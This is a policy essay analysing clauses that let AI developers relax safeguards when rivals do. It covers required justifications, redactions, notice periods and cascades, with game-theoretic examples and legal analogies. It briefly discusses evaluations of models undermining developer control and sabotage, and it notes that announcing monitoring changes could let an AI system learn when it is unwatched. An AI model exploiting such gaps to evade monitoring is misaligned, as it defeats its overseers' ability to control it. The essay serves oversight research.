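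In general, a suitable penalty exists only if *q*/*e* is at least *G*/(*V* − *c*). In the original example, outsiders must be at least 1.11 times as likely to reject a false claim as a true one. A justification helps by making true and false claims easier to tell apart, and a bigger fine can't substitute for that. The cost of paperwork, *c*, matters much less. Raising it from 1 to 3 would lower the highest acceptable penalty only from 45 to 35.

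This also means a larger deposit isn't always better. With $8 billion on deposit and a reputation worth $2 billion, an honest Alder with a 20% chance of being wrongly disbelieved would expect to lose $2 billion, which is all it stood to gain from dropping the filter in the earlier example. People who oppose competitor-conditional clauses may welcome a penalty that deters everyone from using them, but deleting the clause would be simpler and wouldn't risk penalizing an honest developer because of a judge's mistake.

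### Whether reasons make lying easier

The main objection to required justifications is that they also give companies an excuse. A company that would have hesitated to drop its filter without explanation might feel safer doing so once it had a report to show its critics. The political scientists Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested something similar in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012). They found that Americans punished a president less for abandoning a threat if he said that new information had changed his mind.

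In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, new information softened the reaction to broken promises of restraint as well. Trager and Vavreck found that presidents could change the size of the penalty through rhetoric alone, before they had to choose between fighting and backing down.

The finding probably carries over to AI developers, but not completely. "New information" is almost exactly what a competitor-conditional clause requires, so the public may well accept it from Alder as readily as from a president. However, a president's new information is often secret and comes from a foreign country whose objections few voters would believe. Alder's information is about a competitor with its own experts, lawyers and customers that would be eager to object.

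Specialists also seem less forgiving than the members of the public who took the surveys. Oliver Habryka, for example, agreed with Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment but still wanted people to hold the company accountable. Survey respondents had no history with the president in the story, as Habryka had with Anthropic.

A more basic limitation is that these experiments measured how people react to a reason, not how they react when they later learn it was false. An exposed lie could easily anger people more than an unexplained change. If so, giving reasons would lower the penalty for honest developers and raise it for dishonest ones who got caught, as justifications are supposed to do.

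The excuse effect would be dangerous if it made the expected penalty for lying smaller than the gain. Suppose people become so receptive to reasons that *q* falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and *e* from 0.2 to 0.1. A suitable penalty would then have to be between 50 and 90 instead of between 25 and 45. If the actual penalty stays at 30, a liar expects to lose only 6 and gain 10. Reputational penalties don't automatically rise to the required level, so a rule that lets companies offer easy, untestable reasons could be worse than no rule.

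### Human-rights treaties

For decades, governments have had to justify relaxing their own commitments. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a UN treaty, lets them suspend, or "derogate from", some rights in an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. They may never suspend others, such as freedom from torture. Under Article 4(3), a government that derogates must tell the UN secretary-general which rights it has suspended, why, and when the suspension ends.

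*Emergency and Escape* (2011), by Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, examines 586 derogations by 33 countries from this treaty and its European and American counterparts. Stable democracies and countries with strong courts were the most likely both to derogate and to specify which rights they were suspending and for how long. The paper argues that these governments wanted to persuade their own voters and judges that the restrictions were necessary, temporary and lawful.

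Derogation notices work as excuses, but a specific notice also gives critics stated limits to check the government's actions against. In one of the article's examples, a government restricts freedom of assembly and association for twelve months in a region with violent demonstrations. The notice makes people more patient at first, but it also gives them grounds to object if the government suspends other rights, extends the restrictions to other regions or keeps them after the year is up.

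Vague notices offer no such benchmarks. Governments with weak courts and secure leaders tended to file vague notices, if they filed any, and to derogate year after year. Peru filed 264 of the 586 derogations. They peaked in the early 1990s, when President Alberto Fujimori suspended the constitution, shut down Congress and purged the judiciary.

The study *Pandemic Pass?* found that derogations during COVID-19 didn't fit the earlier pattern, in which democracies derogated the most. Guatemala filed 18 pandemic derogations and Peru filed 17.

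According to Hafner-Burton and colleagues, international reviewers have usually deferred to governments on whether an emergency existed, but have often found the measures unnecessary or disproportionate. They are better at catching excessive responses than false triggers. Reviewers of an AI developer's justification could do better on triggers, because testing a competitor's public model is easier than deciding whether a nation's life is in danger.

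The treaties' drafters expected governments to challenge one another's derogations, but governments have rarely done so, and only in Europe. Competing AI developers have more reason to complain, since a developer invoking the clause would be accusing one of them of recklessness. Even so, Birch might stay quiet about Alder's weak justification if it hoped to use a similar one later.

### Trade law

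Trade law requires much more detailed reasons. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Safeguards, a "safeguard" is a temporary restriction on imports that a government can use to protect a domestic industry if imports have surged and are seriously harming it. Officials must first investigate, hear from importers and exporters, and publish a report with reasoned conclusions on all relevant questions of fact and law. The restriction may go no further than necessary and normally expires after four years, or eight with extensions.

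Most of the reports that other governments have challenged have failed the test. In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30% on steel. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the tariffs in November 2003, largely because the American investigators had not adequately explained their conclusions. For example, they had counted imports from Canada and Mexico in assessing the damage, but the tariffs exempted both countries. The investigators had not properly shown that the remaining imports did enough harm by themselves.

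Many people suspected that Bush imposed the tariffs to win votes in steel-producing states. The Appellate Body didn't need to decide whether they were right, because it could compare the official reasons with the evidence and with the tariffs. A mismatch between the reasons and the measure is often the best available sign of a hidden motive, and a reviewer can find it without knowing what the decision-maker was thinking.

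Bush withdrew the tariffs in December 2003, when the European Union was threatening to retaliate. By then they had been in force for about 20 months, and the WTO didn't require the United States to compensate anyone for that period. A developer might also relax its safeguards on a pretext if the only consequence were having to restore them 20 months later, especially if it expected the AI race to be over by then.

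Strict review also has a drawback. The law professor Alan Sykes has argued that the WTO's standards for these reports are so demanding and unclear that even a well-meaning government struggles to meet them. That means a high *e* in the penalty calculation. Governments can meet the standards, as the United States did in 2021 when a WTO panel upheld its restrictions on imported solar panels, but they have reason to look for an easier exception.

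The security exception in trade law is an example of a justification that can be used as a pretext. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade allows a government to take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war and other emergencies in international relations. It also allows the government to withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to those interests. In 1975 Sweden restricted shoe imports on security grounds, arguing that it needed to be able to make its own shoes in an emergency. The United States had previously imposed steel tariffs on other grounds, and in 2018 it imposed them again, citing national security.

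For decades governments disagreed about whether anyone could review a government's claim of an emergency. In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel ruled that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed, but gave governments wide discretion over how to respond. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine were obviously in crisis. In a 2020 case, a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, but saw no plausible connection between that emergency and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute people who pirated a Qatari sports broadcaster.

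WTO panels ruled against the American steel tariffs in 2022 because the tariffs were not a response to war or a comparable emergency. The United States denied that the panels could review its security decisions and appealed to the Appellate Body. That body had lacked enough members to hear cases since December 2019, so the rulings never took effect.

OpenAI's clause resembles the security exception more than the Agreement on Safeguards, because OpenAI judges for itself whether the trigger has occurred and whether the added risk is meaningful. A reasonable compromise, based on the 2019 ruling, would be to let outsiders decide whether a rival had released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and to give the developer more leeway in choosing its response.

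The two rounds of steel tariffs also show why the duty to give reasons should cover every relaxation, whichever rule the developer uses to make it. If invoking the clause requires a 100-page report but rewriting the safety framework requires only a paragraph, a developer will rewrite the framework.

### What a useful justification would contain

Alder's justification should be specific enough for someone to prove it wrong. It should state:

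- which rival system was the trigger, with dated results from sending that system and Alder's own the same dangerous requests
- which safeguards will change, by how much, and which will stay as they are
- why a smaller change wouldn't be enough, and how many more people might get dangerous help, including through rivals' responses
- when Alder first considered the change, why, and who approved it
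- when the relaxation will expire, or what Cedar would have to do for Alder to reverse it
- what evidence Alder has left out, and how much its conclusions depend on that evidence

The list of unchanged safeguards gives outsiders a way to test the developer's stated reason. The ICCPR's ban on suspending certain rights works similarly. As Neumayer (2013) points out in *Do governments mean business when they derogate?*, researchers can check whether governments also violate those rights more often during declared emergencies. If Alder says it will weaken only its chemistry filter, but its biology filter also gets worse, something other than Cedar's behavior is probably the reason.

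The expiry date is meant to keep emergency measures from becoming permanent. Cedar might add a filter after a month, and only an expiry date would oblige Alder to test Cedar's model again and publish a new justification. A developer with a hidden motive would find this harder each time.

Current rules cover only part of the list. Anthropic's extra requirements for marginal-risk arguments include a comparison with competitors, but the company doesn't have to state when it first considered a change or when it will reverse the change. OpenAI's clause requires evidence that its safeguards are still better than the rival's, but that evidence does little to show whether a smaller change would have been enough.

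### Who could check it

Cedar knows its own model best and would be the first to respond to a false accusation, but it would also deny a true one. Independent testers are more credible. To test a filter, they need only an account and a set of dangerous requests that Alder can give them in confidence. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for outside tests of safeguards, but only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants them and high-quality testing is available.

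Testers outside the company can't check when Alder made its decision or how well its internal monitoring works. Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators work inside their companies, and some of these evaluators might be able to check such things. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes employee-like access for a six-person team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, although it can require narrow redactions.

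OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for problems such as deception.

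Those projects are worthwhile, but neither team is responsible for checking why OpenAI relaxes a safeguard. Unless OpenAI extends the pilots, both teams may also be gone before it relaxes one. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the program appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the program falls short of Altman's promise.

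An evaluator inside Alder can examine Alder's motives and its remaining safeguards, but it can't see whether Cedar protects its model weights. METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if both companies agreed, it could in principle compare safeguards that neither would show the other. In a simple arrangement, METR would report only whether the accused company's safeguards are comparable.

Although Anthropic had given METR access, METR (2026) concluded in its review of the company's February 2026 Risk Report that the section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey of how staff used Anthropic's models, which METR said provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, broad questions and framing. A skilled reader can therefore find serious weaknesses in a written justification without proving any statement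 in it false.

### What redactions do to the check

A justification for relaxing safeguards would contain information that a company has good reason to withhold. The requests that got past Cedar's filter could help a terrorist, and details of Alder's monitoring could help a thief or a competitor. But companies can use redactions to hide weak evidence, and readers can't tell why a passage was redacted.

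Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows how much difference this can make. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

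The public statement sounded much more certain than the private one, though it wasn't necessarily false. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly three months after the Risk Report came out. If Alder relaxed its safeguards on the day it published a similar report, a three-month wait for a review would leave plenty of time for a cascade.

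The report's section on misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developers don't want, had a similar problem. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could veto or redact their review under terms that predated METR's new access, but it did neither.

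In both cases the public version made Anthropic look better than the private one did. Two examples from a single report don't establish that companies redact dishonestly. But outsiders know about these examples only because Anthropic let METR read the originals, and companies that show nobody the originals may be hiding more.

A good reviewer can reduce the harm from redactions by judging them. When METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted text and assessed the redactions on four criteria, including the general scope of what Anthropic had removed and whether METR agreed with the company's stated reasons.

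But a company can avoid redactions by leaving sensitive evidence out of the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report had no redactions to comment on, but relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that weren't public. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included this evidence. OpenAI's framework lets the company redact or summarize its disclosures to protect safety or intellectual property, so a rule that covered only redactions would miss the summaries.

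Independent reviewers have to withhold evidence too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose that its findings depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

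That is much better than silent redaction because readers at least know how much they are taking on trust, though they still have to trust METR. In the penalty table, redacting the main evidence lowers the chance of catching a liar and raises the chance of disbelieving an honest developer, until no penalty works. A reviewer who has seen everything can reverse much of that damage, but only for people who trust the reviewer.

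When relaxing a safeguard, Alder could usually publish the results and withhold the method. It could report that Cedar's model answered 85 of 100 dangerous requests and Alder's answered 10, but share the requests only with vetted testers. It is harder to think of a good reason to redact the date when Alder first considered the change, or the names of the people who approved it.

In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give a British House of Commons committee METR's unredacted report. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this "a trade-off". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He said Anthropic could share the report in confidence despite its commercial sensitivity, and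 asked for a copy by 11 December. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

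## Notice periods and the advantage of moving first

A developer that relaxes its safeguards while others are still checking its justification gets a head start on its rivals. A notice period shortens that head start, or removes it if the period is long enough.

### How notice removes the gain from surprise

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar all have filters, and Alder gets *c* = 3 a month while all three keep them. If Alder alone drops its filter, it gets *t* = 5 a month, because it saves money and attracts customers who dislike refusals. Once the others have dropped theirs too, Alder gets only *d* = 1 a month.

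Birch and Cedar need *L* = 3 months to respond. If Alder gives *N* months of notice, Birch and Cedar can use that time to prepare, so Alder's unanswered lead, *k*, is *L* − *N* months, or zero if *N* is greater than *L*. Alder values a payoff next month at 70% of the same payoff now (a discount factor of δ = 0.7).

Alder gets 3 a month during the notice period whatever it plans to do afterwards, so the comparison starts on the day the filter would go. Keeping the filter forever is worth *c*/(1 − δ). Dropping it brings *t* for *k* months and *d* from then on, which is worth

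[*t*(1 − δᵏ) + *d*δᵏ]/(1 − δ)

Keeping the filter is at least as good if *c* ≥ *t* − δᵏ(*t* − *d*), or

δᵏ ≥ (*t* − *c*)/(*t* − *d*)

With these payoffs the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5.

| Notice | Unanswered lead | δᵏ | Value of dropping the filter | Value of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 0.34 | 12.1 | 10 |
| 1 month | 2 months | 0.49 | 10.1 | 10 |
| 2 months | 1 month | 0.70 | 7.3 | 10 |
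| 3 months | None | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |

One month's notice falls just short, and two months' is enough. Three months' notice would work whatever the exact payoffs, because δᵏ is then 1 and the right-hand side is always below 1. This helps anyone writing a rule, since outsiders are unlikely to know what a head start is worth to Alder but may be able to estimate how quickly its rivals could respond.

A developer with a discount factor of 0.7 a month is very impatient. The most hurried developer in the earlier table on reputation, with 10% discounting and a 40% yearly chance that the race ends, would have a factor of about 0.96. With the payoffs used here, it would keep its filter even if its rivals needed 16 months to respond, so it wouldn't need a notice rule. Notice matters most for a developer that expects the race to end within months or has a great deal to gain from a short lead. If relaxing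 alone were worth 20 a month instead of 5, the developer with the 0.96 factor would also relax its filter to get a three-month lead.

### What could go wrong with the calculation

The result assumes that Alder's rivals believe the notice and start preparing at once. If Birch spends three weeks wondering whether Alder is bluffing, a month's notice has the same effect as about a week's. The result also assumes that Birch and Cedar would otherwise keep their filters. If Birch is going to drop its filters anyway, Alder can't preserve the 3 a month by keeping its own.

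Alder may also keep some of its gain after its rivals respond, since customers who switched to it in April might stay after Birch drops its filter in May. If Alder then gets 2.5 a month instead of 1, the right-hand side rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and two months' notice is no longer enough.

The time a competitor needs to respond varies a lot between safeguards. A company can switch off a filter in an afternoon, and in the earlier example Birch followed Alder within ten days, so ten days' notice would remove Alder's head start. If Alder instead cuts back its monitoring and uses the freed computing power to train a better model, Birch may need months to catch up even if it copies the decision immediately.

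Nor does the rule bind a developer that ignores it. Relaxing without notice is worth 12.1 to Alder in the example and keeping the filter is worth 10, so skipping the notice has to cost Alder at least 2.1. That penalty has to be separate from any penalty for a bad justification, because a developer with an excellent reason to relax could still profit from surprise. (The gain is larger still if the rivals never find out.)

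A developer that gives less notice than required could have to pay for each missing day, at a rate based on what a day's head start is worth. US law on mass layoffs has a roughly similar penalty. Large employers must generally give workers 60 days' notice, and one that gives less can owe them back pay and benefits for each missing day.

### What price announcements show

The closest research is about price increases. Sellers of industrial goods often give customers 30 days' notice of an increase, and their competitors hear about it too. *Facilitating Practices* (Holt and Scheffman, 1987) argues that these public announcements can help sellers establish list prices above the competitive level, even without any agreement among them.

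*The Effects of Advance Notice and Best-Price Policies*, a 1985 working paper by Holt and Scheffman, explains the process in more detail. A seller that raises its price alone loses customers. If it announces the increase early, it can withdraw the announcement when nobody follows, so it risks nothing by proposing an increase. In the paper's example, one firm announces a 10% increase 32 days ahead, another replies with 5%, and they settle on a common figure before the 30-day notice deadline. The list price tends to rise to the level preferred by the firm that wants the lowest price, provided that firm has enough capacity to undercut the rest and nobody offers discounts.

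Relaxing a safeguard is usually like cutting a price, because the first company to do it gains, but all of them lose if everyone follows. The best parallel in the working paper is a regulator in British Columbia that required brewers to give 30 days' notice of price changes and banned discounts. Holt and Scheffman conclude that such a policy is likely to keep prices above the competitive level. Higher prices are bad for beer buyers, but the same mechanism would help keep safeguards in place.

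The ban on discounts is essential because high list prices often don't last when sellers can quietly offer selected customers a lower price. An AI developer could do the equivalent by giving one large customer a weaker filter while leaving its published policy unchanged.

Laboratory evidence points the same way. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott had people trade in experimental markets with various combinations of these practices. Holt and Scheffman report that all the practices together raised prices about halfway from the competitive level to the level expected when a few firms each choose how much to produce. But prices stayed closest to the competitive level when sellers gave advance notice without promising every customer the best price. Grether and Plott ran only a few experiments, so it is hard to separate the effects, but notice alone doesn't seem to have raised prices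 much.

Notice could also help developers weaken their safeguards together. Suppose all three want to cut their monitoring costs, but each fears being the only one that critics attack. Each then has a reason not to relax alone, just as a firm has a reason not to raise its price alone. Alder could announce that it will reduce monitoring on 10 April if the others do the same, and withdraw the plan if they don't. A notice rule should therefore let Alder name conditions under which it would keep a safeguard, such as Cedar adding a filter, but not conditions that invite others to relax theirs too.

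### Whether rivals may announce their plans to one another

Holt and Scheffman were writing about a real dispute involving Ethyl and Du Pont, the two largest American makers of lead additives for gasoline. Their contracts promised customers 30 days' notice of price increases, and they usually gave a few days more. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, thought this and other practices helped them keep prices high. In 1983 it ordered both companies to stop announcing changes earlier than their contracts required (*In the Matter of Ethyl Corporation, et al*).

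A federal appeals court threw out the order in 1984. Because the companies had acted independently, without even a tacit agreement, the court said the FTC had to show some sign of oppressive behavior, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of a legitimate business reason. Ethyl had started giving notice when it was the only producer, so the practice could hardly have begun as a signal to rivals. Buyers used the notice to plan their purchases.

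On that reasoning, Alder can probably announce a relaxation in advance, because it has good reasons to tell customers, testers and regulators whether or not Birch hears the announcement. A reply from Birch would be riskier, because competition law treats agreements between rivals much more strictly than independent decisions.

In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The consumers say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations, and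 Altman had replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. The complaint cites both statements as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. By their standard, Alder could safely say "We will keep our filter until at least December". If Alder instead said "We will keep our filter if Birch keeps its own" and Birch publicly accepted, the exchange would look much more like the one in the complaint. Even without a ruling, the complaint may make company lawyers nervous about giving the reassurance that would keep safeguards in place in a stag hunt.

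Conditional plans of this kind are already common. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the arrangement (Bloomberg, *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters*, 2026).

A special exemption looks unlikely. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one, Huamani reports. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

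Companies may not need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on AI safety. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about such cooperation, most opposed an exemption but many wanted official guidance. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes several who suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it expects to challenge a proposed plan. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also sees more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several existing routes with different degrees of legal protection.

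One of the Chamber's experts was more cautious and doubted that the law lets agencies weigh safety benefits against lost competition at all. The expert cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defense that it had banned competitive bidding because bidding would lead to unsafe work.

If the companies that signed the White House accord agreed among themselves to wait 30 days before relaxing any safeguard, they would be agreeing on when to change their products. That restricts competition less than a promise never to relax safeguards, and the Justice Department might well approve it in a business review letter. But a law requiring each company to give notice would carry less antitrust risk, because the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything.

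### How long the notice should last

Three months' notice can be a long time in AI. METR tracks progress with the time horizon, which its researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The table shows how much they would grow at that rate during notice periods of different lengths.

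| Notice period | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% |
| 30 days | 21% |
| 60 days | 46% |
| 90 days | 77% |

At this pace, the evidence in a justification goes out of date quickly. If Alder announces in January that Cedar's model is the most capable one without a filter, that may no longer be true in April. However, a model that can complete longer tasks isn't necessarily more dangerous, and a model already on sale doesn't improve while its developer waits.

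Developers also replace their models quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, 111 days after Opus 4.1, and Opus 4.6 followed 73 days later. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 29 days after GPT-5.1. A 30-day notice about GPT-5.1's filter, issued on the model's release day, would have expired a day after GPT-5.2 came out. The notice should therefore cover the standard that all of a developer's models have to meet. Otherwise, the developer could avoid the wait by launching a new model with a weaker filter.

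Fast progress could call for either longer or shorter notice periods. If developers think the race will end sooner, they discount the future more heavily, and notice has to cover more of the head start. In the earlier example, a fall in δ from 0.7 to 0.5 raises the minimum notice from just over one month to two. But rivals that use AI to write their software may respond in two weeks instead of three months, and a two-week notice would then remove the whole head start.

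Outsiders also need time to check a change. They can test a public model's filter in days, but METR's review of the research section in Anthropic's August risk report came out almost three months after the report. For a filter, 30 days seems a reasonable default because it is longer than Birch's ten-day response and leaves time to repeat Alder's tests. A change to monitoring or the protection of model weights probably needs 60 to 90 days, because outsiders can't check it without access to the company.

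### What waiting costs

An honest developer also loses from the delay. Suppose Cedar really has dropped its filter, and Alder gains nothing while it keeps its own filter but gains 1 a month once it relaxes. At a discount factor of 0.7, relaxing immediately is worth 3.3 to Alder and relaxing after two months is worth 1.6, so the notice period removes about half of the benefit. A more patient developer, with a discount factor of 0.96, would lose about 8%.

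These are mostly commercial losses, and a company can survive two months of them. But delay could sometimes harm other people. Suppose criminals are attacking hospitals through an unknown software flaw, and Alder's filter blocks requests from the hospitals' engineers for help analyzing the malicious code. Waiting 30 days to loosen the filter would be absurd. Even then, Alder could probably lift the restriction for verified hospital staff and keep it for everyone else.

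A competitor's recklessness rarely creates an emergency of this kind. Cedar's release makes Alder's filter less useful, not harmful, so Alder may have reason to relax it eventually but hardly ever right away. The main exception would be if Alder's safeguards were keeping people from stopping an attack that used Cedar's model.

Attackers can also learn from the announcement which safeguards will weaken and when. This is a small problem for a filter on a public model, because the filter works until the last day of the notice period, and after that anyone with an account can find out that it is gone. Someone planning to misuse the model might wait a few weeks for an easier attempt. That is a real drawback, but the wait also gives the police and Alder's own investigators more time.

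The protection of model weights is different, because thieves can't easily test it from outside. If Alder announced that it would stop checking employees' devices in one of its offices on 10 April, it would show thieves how and when to attack. It should tell the public only that it intends to lower its standard for protecting weights, and give the details to a regulator or an embedded evaluator. Internal monitoring needs similar care, because an AI system that read the announcement might learn when its developer would stop watching for certain behavior.

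### Fixed periods, scaled periods and emergencies

A fixed notice period is the easiest kind to enforce, because anyone can check whether 30 days have passed and Alder can't shorten the wait by calling its change minor. But Alder would have to wait as long to make a small correction that stops a filter from refusing chemistry homework as it would to remove every protection against biological weapons.

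Scaling the notice period to the danger avoids this. Security researchers already do this in the opposite situation, where publishing sooner can protect people. Google's Project Zero team, which looks for software flaws, normally gives a product's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, but only 7 days if attackers are already exploiting it.

More dangerous changes to AI safeguards should usually require longer notice periods. The rule needs a measurable dividing line, because developers have an incentive to describe their changes as harmless. It might require 14 days' notice if a change lets through fewer than 5 additional requests from an agreed set of 100 dangerous ones, and 60 days otherwise. A developer could try to avoid the longer period by making five changes that each let through 4 more requests, so the rule should add up all the changes over a year. If a safeguard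 can't be scored this way, the longer period should apply by default.

Either system needs an exception for emergencies, and exceptions tend to grow. US federal agencies must normally publish a new rule at least 30 days before it takes effect, but they can skip the wait if they have "good cause" and publish their reasons. A similar exception lets them skip asking for public comments. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that agencies issued about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first asking for comments, often citing good cause.

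A time limit would reduce the incentive to abuse the emergency exception. Suppose Alder can relax a safeguard immediately in an emergency but must restore it after 14 days unless it has completed the normal notice period. In the original example, a false emergency would give Alder an extra 2 a month for about half a month, or a little under 1 in total, compared with 2.1 for a permanent relaxation without notice. The penalty for a false claim can therefore be smaller, but without any penalty Alder would still gain from every emergency it invented.

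Alder should publish its reasons within a day or two and limit the change to the people and requests that the emergency involves. An outside reviewer should then decide whether there was an emergency, even if Alder has already restored the safeguard. If a 14-day emergency ended without a review, Alder could declare another one the following week.

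## Whether notice lets rivals correct course before a cascade

A notice period also gives the company whose conduct prompted the notice time to correct it. If Cedar adds a filter to its model before Alder removes its own, Alder no longer has a reason to go ahead, and neither do the developers that would have followed it. This works only if Cedar can finish in time and the other developers don't panic while they wait.

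### A cascade with dates

This example adds a fourth developer, Dogwood, to the earlier one and counts days from Cedar's release of its unfiltered model (day 0). Alder's clause lets it relax its safeguards because of that release. Birch competes mainly with Alder, so its clause lets it relax once Alder has. Dogwood's clause lets it relax only after both Alder and Birch have. All three act as soon as their clauses allow, but each must give 60 days' notice and cancel its plan if its trigger disappears during that period.

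If Cedar has a working filter by day 45, testers have 15 days to check it before Alder's 60-day notice ends. Alder then cancels its plan to remove its own filter, so Birch and Dogwood have no trigger for relaxing their safeguards. If Cedar needs 90 days, Alder removes its filter on day 60, and whether Birch and Dogwood can follow depends on the wording of their clauses.

If those clauses count only relaxations already in force, the notice periods run one after another, because Birch can't give notice until Alder removes its filter on day 60, and Dogwood can't until Birch removes its own on day 120. If the clauses also count announcements, Birch can give notice on day 0, as soon as it hears Alder's, and Dogwood can do so the same day. All three notice periods then end on day 60.

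| | Clauses count only relaxations in force | Clauses also count announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's filter goes | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Birch's filter goes | Day 120, unless Alder restores its own first | Day 60 |
| Dogwood's filter goes | Day 180, unless Alder or Birch restores its own first | Day 60 |
| Filters gone when Cedar finishes on day 90 | 1 | 3 |

When the notices run one after another, Cedar finishes adding its filter on day 90, 30 days before Birch is due to remove its own. That helps only if Alder restores its filter, because Birch is reacting to Alder. The promise suggested earlier, to restore a filter within 30 days of the rival adding one, would let Alder wait until day 120, which is too late to stop Birch. With a 14-day promise, Alder would restore its filter by day 104 and Birch would cancel its removal. The public would have gone 44 days without Alder's filter, while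 Birch's and Dogwood's stayed in place. With parallel notices and the same promise, Birch and Dogwood would also each go 58 days without a filter, bringing the combined total to 160 days.

Consecutive notices also let Birch see what happens to Alder. If customers leave or regulators open an investigation after day 60, Birch has two months to reconsider. With parallel notices, Birch has to decide before anyone knows how customers and regulators will react.

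A rival's relaxation should therefore trigger a clause only once it is in force. OpenAI's clause, read literally, already works this way, since an announcement alone wouldn't trigger it. The exception Anthropic adopted in 2024 also covered a developer that was about to pass a danger threshold, which is closer to letting an announcement trigger it.

All of this assumes that Cedar wants to repair its safeguards. In the prisoner's dilemma, being the only company without a filter is worth 4 to Cedar, so it has no reason to add one while that advantage lasts. Alder's notice sets a date when the advantage ends. After day 60, Cedar can expect 2 if it still has no filter, or 3 if it has added one and Alder has cancelled. A believable notice therefore gives even a selfish rival a reason to add a filter, but also to wait until the last moment, because each day without one before the deadline is still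 worth 4. Alder should set an earlier date for the repair, such as day 45, so that testers have time to check it.

A notice period can also be too short to motivate a rival. If Cedar knows the work will take 90 days and Alder will relax its safeguards after 60 regardless of Cedar's progress, Cedar may not start. Alder could offer to extend the notice by 30 days if outside testers confirm that the work is well under way.

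### When other developers relax first

Suppose Alder has promised to give notice and Birch hasn't. Alder announces that it will drop its filter in two months unless Cedar repairs its model. Birch could wait, or it could drop its own filter that afternoon and have two months without competition from Alder's unfiltered model.

The payoffs from the earlier first-mover example show when Birch would do this. Birch gets 3 a month while it and Alder both keep their filters, 5 a month if it alone drops its filter, and 1 a month once both have dropped theirs. Let *p* be Birch's estimate of the chance that Cedar will finish in time and Alder will cancel. Assume that if Birch drops its filter first, Alder drops its own after two months whatever Cedar does.

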